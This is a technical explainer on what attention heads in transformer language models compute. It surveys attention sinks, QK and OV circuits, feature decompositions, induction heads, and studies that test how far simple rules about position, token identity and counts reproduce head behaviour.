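# What attention heads in language models track beyond word identity and surface statistics

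## What does an attention head compute, and what is a surface statistic?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Predicting well requires information from earlier tokens, sometimes thousands of words back, and attention heads are the parts that carry this information to the current position. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Some follow a simple rule, such as "attend to the previous token". For others, nobody has found such a rule, and researchers have proposed that these heads respond to what a word means, how it sounds, the role a person plays in a sentence, or the task that a prompt sets. To judge these proposals, we need to know exactly what a head computes and which simpler explanations to rule out.

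### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. It had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output, each with six layers. Each attention layer had eight heads working in parallel. Most language models since then keep only the decoder and use far more layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), for example, has 96.

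The model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. This is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into logits, one number per vocabulary entry, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

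*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different subspaces without disturbing each other. The vector at the word "cat" starts by encoding the token "cat" and its position. Twenty layers later, it may also encode that this cat belongs to a neighbour and is the subject of the sentence, and a head in layer 21 can read all of this information.

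### The attention formula

Take one head and one position $t$, the query position. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_t$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_t = W_Q x_t$. At every position $i$ up to and including $t$, the key positions, it computes a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Then

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

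The score $s_{t,i}$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax function, the middle expression, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values. $W_O$ then maps the average back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $t$. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, because they suspected that dot products grow large when $d_k$ is large and push the softmax into a region where training gradients almost vanish.

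Suppose, leaving that division out, that a text has three tokens, the third is the query position, and the query vector is $(2, 1)$. The keys are $(1, 0)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(0, 1)$, which gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, with a sum of 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With values of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the blend is $(0.91, 0.33)$. If the second key changes so that its score is also 2, the weight on the first position drops from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the first position's score is the same, because each weight depends on the scores of all the key positions.

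A head's attention pattern is the table of weights for all query and key positions. Most pictures of attention heads show this pattern.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

Because the weights sum to one, a head must always attend to something. When no position matches, most heads put their weight on the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text that has no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer (cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, give the first token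 an average weight above 0.3.

Barbero and colleagues also examined one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply; otherwise it attends to the start marker. The value vector is shortest at the start marker and longest at the apostrophe, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

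The sum-to-one rule seems to force this, because an idle head must still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must output the average of the past tokens at a trigger position and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can bring its error towards zero only by placing a weight close to 1 on a fixed sink whenever the trigger is absent. Models trained with ReLU attention, which has no such rule, solved the task equally well without forming a sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that models have so many idle heads because idleness keeps the vectors at different positions from blurring into one another over many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had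 removed the start marker. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the first-token sink to a subnetwork of two blocks and found that it needs no semantic content. A bright column over the first token in an attention map is therefore poor evidence that the head is picking up information there.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

The four matrices in a head only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score, again without the scaling, gives

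$$s_{t,i} = x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_i ,$$

so the single matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head looks. Elhage and colleagues call this part the QK circuit. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, and it determines what the head writes once it has attended somewhere.

The separation causes some of a model's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found that a head which makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the head never handles the three words jointly. Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit uses "keep" to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely.

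A label for a head can also be right about one circuit and wrong about the other. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes an output that becomes active when the previous token is an adjective. Such a head attends by position, but what it writes depends on semantic information about the token it attends to. Someone who saw only the attention pattern would label the head "previous token" and miss what it writes.

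### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The attention score measures how well two vectors match but doesn't show what about them matches. To find out, researchers break the vectors into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties of the text, such as "the current token is a first name". There are usually more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and researchers need a tool to find them.

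A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives its encoder as $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$ and its decoder as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$, where $h$ lists the feature activations and is longer than $x$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero.

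Now write $f_j(x)$ for the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ for its direction. Because the score is linear in each of its two vectors, it splits into a sum over pairs:

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} f_j(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, \big(d_j^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Each term pairs one feature at the query position with one feature at the key position. The bracket depends only on the head's weights and the feature directions, while the two activations depend on the text. Suppose two features are active at the query position with strengths 2 and 1, one feature is active at the key position with strength 2, and the brackets for the two pairs are 0.6 and −0.2. The first pair raises the score by $2 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, and the second lowers it by 0.4, since $1 \times 2 \times (-0.2) = -0.4$, so the score is 2.

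Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this decomposition to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the text mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features contributed independently to the relevant scores. A "Mary" feature at the query position matched a "token after Mary" feature at the key position, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature matched its counterpart. A single score can therefore mix exact word matching with matching by kinship, and there may be no good answer to which of the two the head is "really" doing. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, since several other pairs also contributed. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive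 Covariances*, reach a similar view without a sparse autoencoder. They isolate small subspaces of the space that queries and keys share, and high scores arise where query and key features align within one of those subspaces.

The decomposition is incomplete. It explains scores but not the competition between positions, so it can show why a head favours one word without showing why it gives another less attention. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the effective $W_{QK}$ depend on the positions of the two tokens, so part of the score comes from information that is not in the residual stream. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct goes into the error terms.

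### The literal induction head

Heads in different layers can combine, and the best understood combination produces the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token ([A][B] … [A] → [B]).

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the mechanism as a circuit of two heads. A head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at B's position also encodes that A came just before. The induction head itself is in a later layer. At the second A, its query matches keys that encode "A came just before", so it attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's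 keys. This requires two layers, so a one-layer model has no induction heads. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on a sequence of random tokens that repeats in the same order. Knowing familiar word pairs doesn't help predict the next token in such a sequence. Induction heads still pick out the right token, so they do not rely on a stored table of word sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the sequence, they predict B when A appears again, whatever A and B are. This is literal induction when the second A must be the same token as the first.

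### Ablation, patching and probes

Researchers ablate a component to see what the model gets wrong without it. They replace the component's output either with zeros or with the output's average over a set of texts.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If the output moves towards the answer for the first text, the vector carried some of the information that differs between the two texts.

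A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but not whether the model uses it, because probing doesn't alter the vectors.

The choice of replacement affects the result of an ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, and using it can push the model into states that it never reaches on normal text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an output with its average over a set of texts deletes only the information that varies across those texts. If every text is in English, the information that the text is English remains. The result of an ablation therefore always depends on the set of texts used.

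Patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another, gives finer control. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying in vectors from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that store the language. Copying a vector from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original vector was necessary for the answer, and copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, so someone relying only on the first test could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

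Features from a sparse autoencoder also need testing, because someone names each one by looking at the texts that activate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a feature as scientifically useful only when a causal test supports its name.

### Surface statistics, from position to fixed patterns

A surface statistic is a property of a token string that a program could compute without using the tokens' meanings. For example, a program could count the tokens in "the dog saw the cat, and the cat ran." by treating each word and each punctuation mark as one token.

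| Surface statistic | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An index | "ran" is token 10 |
| Token identity | Reading one token | The token before "ran" is "cat" |
| Frequency | Occurrences of a token, here or in a large corpus | "the" occurs 3 times |
| Counts and ratios | A tally over the whole string | Length 11; punctuation density 2/11; type-token ratio 8/11 |
| Fixed token patterns | Particular tokens in a particular order | "dog … ran", with any gap |

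The type-token ratio is the number of different tokens divided by the number of tokens, a rough measure of how varied the vocabulary is.

A transformer can compute these statistics easily. A head that gives every position the same score has equal weights, so its output is the average of the values. If punctuation marks have a value of 1 and all other tokens a value of 0, the output at the full stop is 2/11, the punctuation density. One head in the first layer can do this. The type-token ratio takes one more step, because an earlier head must first mark which tokens are repeats. When a head's activity rises and falls with a property such as a text's formality, it is worth checking whether the head may only be tracking an average of this kind.

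Fixed patterns with a gap are called skip-grams, and a single head can easily produce them. Friedman and colleagues describe an output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, that activates at "then" when "If" has appeared earlier. They distinguish skip-gram rules from absence rules, where a token blocks the usual effect ("Montreal … speaks" makes "English" less likely, while other Canadian cities would make it more likely), and from counting rules, where the outcome depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. Absence and counting rules both arise because key positions compete with each other. Literal induction is also a surface pattern, though close to the boundary. It needs two variables instead of two particular tokens, but a program that compares strings could carry it out.

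The rival explanations involve properties that no such program computes directly. The token "bank" means different things in a sentence about a river and in a contract. "John thanked Mary" and "Mary thanked John" have the same length, vocabulary and ratios, but a different person is thanked. That person's role also survives rewording, since Mary is still the one thanked in "Mary got thanks from John", although her name now comes first. A task is what a prompt asks for, such as translating a word or giving its opposite, and the same input word can appear in prompts for either. Style and topic are harder to separate from surface statistics because they strongly affect the ones in the table. A text about baseball uses "pitcher" often, and a terse writer has short sentences and more full stops per word. For style and topic, a correlation between a head and the property is almost no evidence that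 the head tracks it until someone has held the counts fixed.

### Token identity as input, meaning as relation

Calling a head "semantic" can mean that it links words related in meaning, or that its attention depends on what a word means in its context. These two senses are often confused. Elhage and colleagues found a one-layer model with the pattern "Israel … K" followed by "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The link reflects a fact about the world, but the head needs only the tokens "Israel" and "K" as input. A head that attends from "cat" to an earlier "dog" may work the same way. Meaning explains which pairs score high, but training has already stored the relation in the weights, so a large enough table of token pairs would reproduce the head's scores.

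In the first layer, a head's attention scores can depend only on the two tokens being compared and their positions, because the vectors it reads contain only the token embedding and perhaps the token's position. From the second layer on, a head can also respond to information that earlier heads and MLPs computed from the rest of the text.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "a real laugh". The tokens alone don't explain this attention, but the feature pairs do. The strongest pair joined an Ivory Coast feature at the query position to a Zambian feature at the "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature at that position after attending from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and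 colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. For the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so the head mostly kept attending when the country was out of place in the text. A table of token pairs could not predict this, since the weight on the "a" depends on a name that appears elsewhere in the text.

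## How much of a head's behaviour can simple rules reproduce?

The head that attended from "Ivory" to the "a" in "a real laugh" followed no rule about tokens or positions, but we can't tell from one head what is typical. Several groups have therefore written simple rules, run them on a text, and measured how much of the heads' behaviour the rules reproduce. The result depends heavily on whether they compare where a head attends, what it outputs, or how well the model still predicts after a rule replaces the head.

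### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

An early attempt, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. It looked mainly at the encoder, whose 48 heads can attend both forwards and backwards in the source sentence. It called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always the previous or the next token. For every positional head, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

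To test whether heads track grammar, Voita and colleagues ran a parser, a program that marks grammatical relations, over the same sentences and counted how often a head's largest weight linked, say, a verb and its subject. But subjects usually stand close to their verbs, so a head that always attends to the next word will often link the two without tracking grammar. The researchers therefore called a head syntactic only if it beat the best fixed position by at least 10%. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head linked subjects to their verbs 70% of the time, compared with 45% for the best fixed position. From objects to their verbs, the figures were 84% and 46%. For adjectives and the nouns they modify, the figures were 81% and 80%, so a head that seems to link adjectives to nouns may just be attending to the neighbouring word.

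In every model, one head in the first layer mattered far more to the output than the others in that layer, and it attended most to rare words. In the subtitle model, a rule that picks the rarest token from a list of word frequencies would match this head in 66% of sentences, and the head attended most to one of the two rarest tokens in 83%. These figures exclude sentences in which even the rarest token was very common.

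Voita and colleagues then gave each head a gate that could shut it off, and continued to train the model with a penalty on open gates. On one English–Russian dataset, they could remove 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lose only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score that compares translations with human ones. The full model scored about 30. The positional and syntactic heads lasted longest, which suggests that heads with simple functions contributed most to translation. However, the encoder kept learning as heads were removed, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well. The experiment therefore shows that a retrained encoder can manage with ten heads, but it gives less evidence about what the other 38 did before they were removed.

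### Programs that predict attention patterns

Hand-written rules cover only the patterns that somebody has thought of. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write the rules instead. For each head, they recorded attention patterns on a set of short texts, kept the largest 2.5% of the weights, and put examples into a prompt asking for a Python program that takes only the text and returns a complete table of attention weights. They then gave the language model the program's best and worst cases, had it revise the program once, and kept whichever version fitted held-out texts better. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total. Three of the models, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, predict the next token. The fourth, BERT-base, is an older Google model that fills in missing words and attends in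 both directions.

To compare the real weights $a_{t,k}$ with the predicted weights $p_{t,k}$, they used an overlap measure called intersection over union. For every pair of query position $t$ and key position $k$, one takes the smaller and the larger of the two weights, and then divides the total of the smaller ones by the total of the larger ones:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{t,k}\min(a_{t,k},\,p_{t,k})}{\sum_{t,k}\max(a_{t,k},\,p_{t,k})}.$$

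Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The smaller values for each token sum to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Because the weights at each query position sum to one, the overlap equals $(1-d)/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the share of the weight that the program puts in the wrong place (here 0.2). An overlap of 79% means about 12% of the weight is misplaced, and an overlap of 61% means about 24%.

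Hayes and colleagues scored each head in two ways: with the program written for it, and with the best program from the whole library.

| Model | Heads | Program written for the head | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 46% | 69% | 61% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 28% | 74% | 67% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | – | 79% | – |

These are means over all heads in a model. The best programs clearly beat uniform and random patterns in every model, though BERT is the hardest to fit. The paper does not explain why its main text and appendix give different means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. It also describes the Llama-3B scores as generally moderate compared with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's higher mean. Hayes and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to fit, perhaps because each head has a narrower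 function, but I would not rely on this trend given the discrepancies.

For 95.8% of GPT-2 heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama heads, the best program was one that the language model had written for another head. The high scores therefore come from searching a large library for a program that fits. The programs that the language model wrote from a head's own patterns scored much worse on that head, and for TinyLlama they mostly failed.

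A program that produces a similar attention pattern may not have the same effect in the model, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the running models with their programs. They started with the heads whose programs overlapped most with their attention patterns and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three next-token models. They also ran two controls, following the same order. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, for instance a grammatical program in place of a first-token one, and perplexity rose by more than 1000% within the first 5–10% of heads. In the second, they set each head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this raised perplexity less than the wrong program but more than the right one at every level of replacement.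 In TinyLlama, zeroing heads had the same effect as replacing them with their programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

### What the programs leave out

Hayes and colleagues explain the TinyLlama result by noting that the heads programs fit best are largely attention sinks, which contribute so little that it makes little difference whether they are replaced with programs or removed. Programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial share of GPT-2's heads and dominate its early layers.

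A program can have a high overlap with heads like these and still miss their function. For example, one Gemma 7B head attends to the start marker unless the previous token is an apostrophe. If one token in fifty follows an apostrophe, a program that always returns the start marker misplaces only 2% of the attention weight. Its overlap is 96%, even though it ignores apostrophes, the only thing the head responds to. Hayes and colleagues caution that heads in their first-token group may do something else on some tokens, and an average over all tokens barely reflects those cases.

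A program can also use more than surface rules. The programs could call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing language, and the prompt encouraged the language model to look for grammatical patterns. A program that uses spaCy to find the subject of a verb may be short, but spaCy's parser is a trained model. In the middle layers of GPT-2, where grammatical programs fit a larger share of the heads, a good fit therefore shows that the pattern can be described in grammatical terms, but not that word identity, position and counts would have been enough to reproduce it.

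Hayes and colleagues also used easy texts. They wrote and scored their programs, and measured perplexity, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Those stories would contain little text relevant to a head that follows legal definitions or closes brackets in code. The researchers did test the altered models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with questions about science, physical objects, social situations and cause and effect, and found no significant loss with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same scores until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Benchmark scores over that range therefore can't show whether a program reproduces its head faithfully.

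The program also replaces only the head's attention pattern. The head's original OV circuit still computes its output, using vectors to which earlier layers have added context.

Even by this generous standard, a substantial fraction of heads stayed below an overlap of 60%, meaning their best program misplaced at least a quarter of the weight. Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the damage at high replacement levels to these heads. Each program was revised only once, so some of these heads may follow rules that nobody has written yet, and a low score is weak evidence that no rule exists.

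### Skip-grams, distractors and counts

Friedman and colleagues tried to predict each head's output in GPT-2 small. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of every head. For each output feature, they then searched for pairs of input features, one at the current position and one earlier, that would activate it. For a pair to be useful, the weights must make the current feature attend to the earlier one, and the earlier one must increase the output feature's activation when the head attends to it.

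A single pair explains most of the behaviour of the feature that activates at "then" after an earlier "If". Other features need a list of pairs. One in the first layer responds to texts about cars, and its list pairs an earlier "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with later tokens such as "sober" and "cruise". Each entry in a first-layer list is a pair of tokens, so a program could check a text against the list by matching tokens alone, although someone who saw only the texts that activate this feature might reasonably conclude that the head tracks a topic.

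One token can block a rule, as in the "twitter" example. A first-layer feature normally activates at "com" in a web address, because "com" attends to the earlier "://". The weights give this pair an attention score of 0.079, and "://" pushes the feature up by 0.119. If the address contains "twitter", that token has a higher attention score (0.097) but pushes the feature down by 0.007. It draws attention away from "://", so the feature stays off. The full rule is "the end of a web address, unless it contains 'twitter'". Reading examples where the feature is active would not reveal the exception, because "twitter" is missing from them.

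Friedman and colleagues give three figures for how common such absence rules are: over a fourth of features in the first layer, over a third of skip-gram features in the first layer, and a majority of skip-gram features overall. A plot in their appendix shows the share rising towards the higher layers, so a minority in the first layer is compatible with a majority overall, but the plot does not settle whether the first-layer figure is closer to a fourth or a third. The criterion is also fairly easy to meet. For a feature's strongest pair, they check whether any other input feature has a higher attention score and a negative push, and with 24,576 input features, one often will. In real text, this distractor was present in only 5–25% of the examples that contained the skip-gram. It does have an effect when present, since the output feature became weaker with each copy when they put one to four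 copies of the distracting token in front of a text.

Counting rules were rarer, and Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few. One first-layer feature tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. A head can count like this because each occurrence draws attention away from the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Suppose the exponential of the score is 4 for the first token and 1 for each "games", and other tokens get almost nothing. One occurrence then receives 1/5 of the attention, two receive 2/6 and three receive 3/7, so the output grows with the count, but by less each time. Heads can also use counting for other purposes, such as measuring the width of a line in characters.

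Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. However, the test was lenient, because the rules only had to separate the texts with the highest activations from random texts in which the feature was inactive. Random texts rarely resemble those that activate the feature, so the test rarely penalises a rule for being too broad, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge.

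The rules fit worse in higher layers and needed more terms there. In the first layer, an "If … then" rule is about the string itself, but in layer 8 a rule of the same form may link two quite abstract properties. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2, where earlier layers were harder to fit. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one concerns where heads attend and the other concerns when their outputs become active.

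### One table of averages for every head

Both of these studies left most of the model unchanged. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced the attention patterns and outputs of all heads at once. Their substitute is similar to the table of token pairs that failed in the Zambia example.

For each head, they went through a large corpus and recorded $W_{st}$, the average attention that token $s$ pays to token $t$ when $t$ is present. They also recorded $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head writes when it attends to $t$. If every token in a text occurs only once, the substitute output for a current token $s$ is

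$$\hat z=\sum_{t}\hat A_{t}\,\mu_t,\qquad \hat A_{t}=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}W_{st'}},$$

where both sums run over the tokens in the text. If "cat" on average gives 0.3 of its attention to "dog" and 0.1 to "the", and the text contains nothing else, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The order of the words makes no difference, and neither does anything that earlier layers have worked out about this particular dog. Adler and colleagues made the substitution wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers roughly two thirds of positions.

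Early in training, the substitute is almost perfect. In three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with many published intermediate versions, it changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) up to about step 100, although the models' losses had already fallen by more than three nats. So the models do use context at this stage, but only which words are in it. Soon after step 128, a gap opened between the losses with and without the substitute, and it grew through the period in which induction heads form. It opened at the same point in the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, and the largest, with 12 billion. By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses than the smaller ones, but with the substitute all three did about equally badly, so a table of token averages does not capture what the larger models gain from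 their size.

In fully trained models, the substitute is expensive:

| Text | GPT-2, all heads replaced | Gemma-2-2B, all heads replaced | GPT-2, words shuffled | Gemma-2-2B, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | +9.19 | +14.01 | +7.09 | +5.03 |
| Tasks set by five examples | +9.90 | +18.02 | +5.86 | +6.33 |
| Natural text | +2.36 | +2.36 | +2.53 | +2.72 |
| Random tokens, no repeats to copy | −0.82 | +2.00 | +0.20 | +0.21 |

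The figures are increases in loss, in nats. On natural text, an increase of 2.36 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about a tenth of its former probability. This increase does not isolate what heads do beyond surface statistics, because the table of averages ignores word order, which is a surface property. For the last two columns, Adler and colleagues left the model alone and shuffled the text before the current token. On natural text, this raised the loss about as much as replacing every head. Much of the increase from replacing the heads could therefore come from losing heads that follow simple rules about position and order.

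Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their average output departs from the table's prediction. Five of the top twenty carry information about absolute position and three are induction heads, and neither role requires information about what words mean.

### Adding distance to the rule

The obvious repair is to let a rule use distance as well as word identity. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits each key into a part for the position and a part for the token. The attention weight is then proportional to a product,

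$$a_{n,i}\;\propto\;\mathrm{pos}(n,i)\times\mathrm{content}(x_n,x_i),$$

where the first factor is the head's built-in preference for some positions over others and the second depends on the tokens $x_n$ and $x_i$. The positional factor tends to keep its shape as the current position moves along the text, so distance is what counts, and the current token has only a weak influence on it.

*Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) reports something similar for the raw scores. A sum of separate parts for the distance, the key and the query accounts for the great majority of their variance, across layers and heads. However, the query part adds the same amount to every score for a given query, so it cancels in the softmax. If the sum were exact, a head would favour the same positions whatever the current token was. An induction head could not work that way, because it has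 to attend to different tokens after "Mary" and after "John". The matching between query and key must therefore lie in the small remaining part of the variance, and a small difference in scores can be enough to decide which position gets the most attention.

### A census of Mistral-7B

To find out which parts of a long text a model uses, Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, first measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their attention in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each of 102,400 query positions, he sorted the attention weights by what was at the key position. He counted sinks separately, defining them broadly as the start marker, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any position that took more than 5% of a passage's attention. Sinks received 60% of the total attention. The rest was divided as follows.

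| Where the remaining attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets and earlier copies of the current token | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

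Just over half of non-sink attention is local, within 64 tokens, and this share hardly changes with depth. Distant content words receive less than a fifth. Oskin regards distant function words as a kind of overflow for the sinks, because the heads that attend to them most barely help predict the next token.

The sinks may also explain why the wrong-category programs did so much damage in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. A head that attends to sinks is idle, and making it bring in information from other tokens can do more harm than removing it. When Oskin took the attention that a head gives to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens, the loss rose more than when he removed the head, in both layers he tested.

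Hardly any head specialised in a single operation from this table. By Oskin's criterion, 1,005 of the 1,024 heads were diffuse, and in the median head the top operation accounted for only 23% of non-sink attention. These heads are much less specialised than the sharp positional heads in the translation encoders. Part of the difference comes from how finely one divides the categories. When Oskin merged all the local ones, 191 heads were almost purely local. Still, for most of these heads, a label such as "previous-token head" describes a tendency and leaves out most of what they attend to.

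The shares are also less informative about rules than they seem. A head that attends to "content words 65 or more tokens back" has picked a few words out of hundreds, and predicting its pattern would require knowing which words and why. Oskin studied this in 16 heads in the middle layers, which he calls reader heads. They attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and what followed that occurrence helps to predict the next token. Much of this is literal induction. Averaged over all heads, a position that follows a one-token match with the current text received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance. The factor was 3.8 for a two-token match and 4.6 for three tokens or more. A program that compares strings could apply a rule like this.

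A common word like "the" has many earlier occurrences, and the heads must select one. Oskin compared their selections with those of four methods that use only the text. The simplest takes the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it, and another uses a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens. In each case, Oskin copied the word that followed the selected occurrence and measured how much this improved a fixed word-based prediction of the model's output. The reader heads added about 1.6 percentage points of agreement with the model, compared with 0.83 to 0.96 for the text-only methods.

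The heads and the longest-match rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In roughly a tenth of cases, the heads' choice led to the right word and the rule's choice did not. In about four out of five of those cases, the tokens just before the heads' chosen occurrence did not match the current ones at all. In one passage, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", and the heads had attended to "to tell the coach" in the scene just before. In another, at "said the", the heads attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads seem to prefer an occurrence from the same scene or about the same person, which no rule based on matching strings would do.

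This evidence has limits. Oskin selected the disagreements partly because the longest-match rule had failed, so we would expect little matching text in them. He also did not measure how often such occurrences appear among all the candidates. He did not ablate any of the heads, so the link between their choices and the model's predictions is a correlation. Every occurrence he considered contained the current token, so even here the less obvious criterion only decides among exact word matches.

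## Why can attention patterns and word counts mislead about a head?

Oskin sorted attention by the token at each attended position, and Hayes and colleagues scored their programs by how well the programs predicted which positions a head attends to. Both methods treat the attended token as a guide to what the head does. The token can mislead because the vector at its position may also contain unrelated information that an earlier head put there. A head may also write something quite different from the word it attends to. Counting the words that a head attends to, or how often two words occur together, does not reveal either problem.

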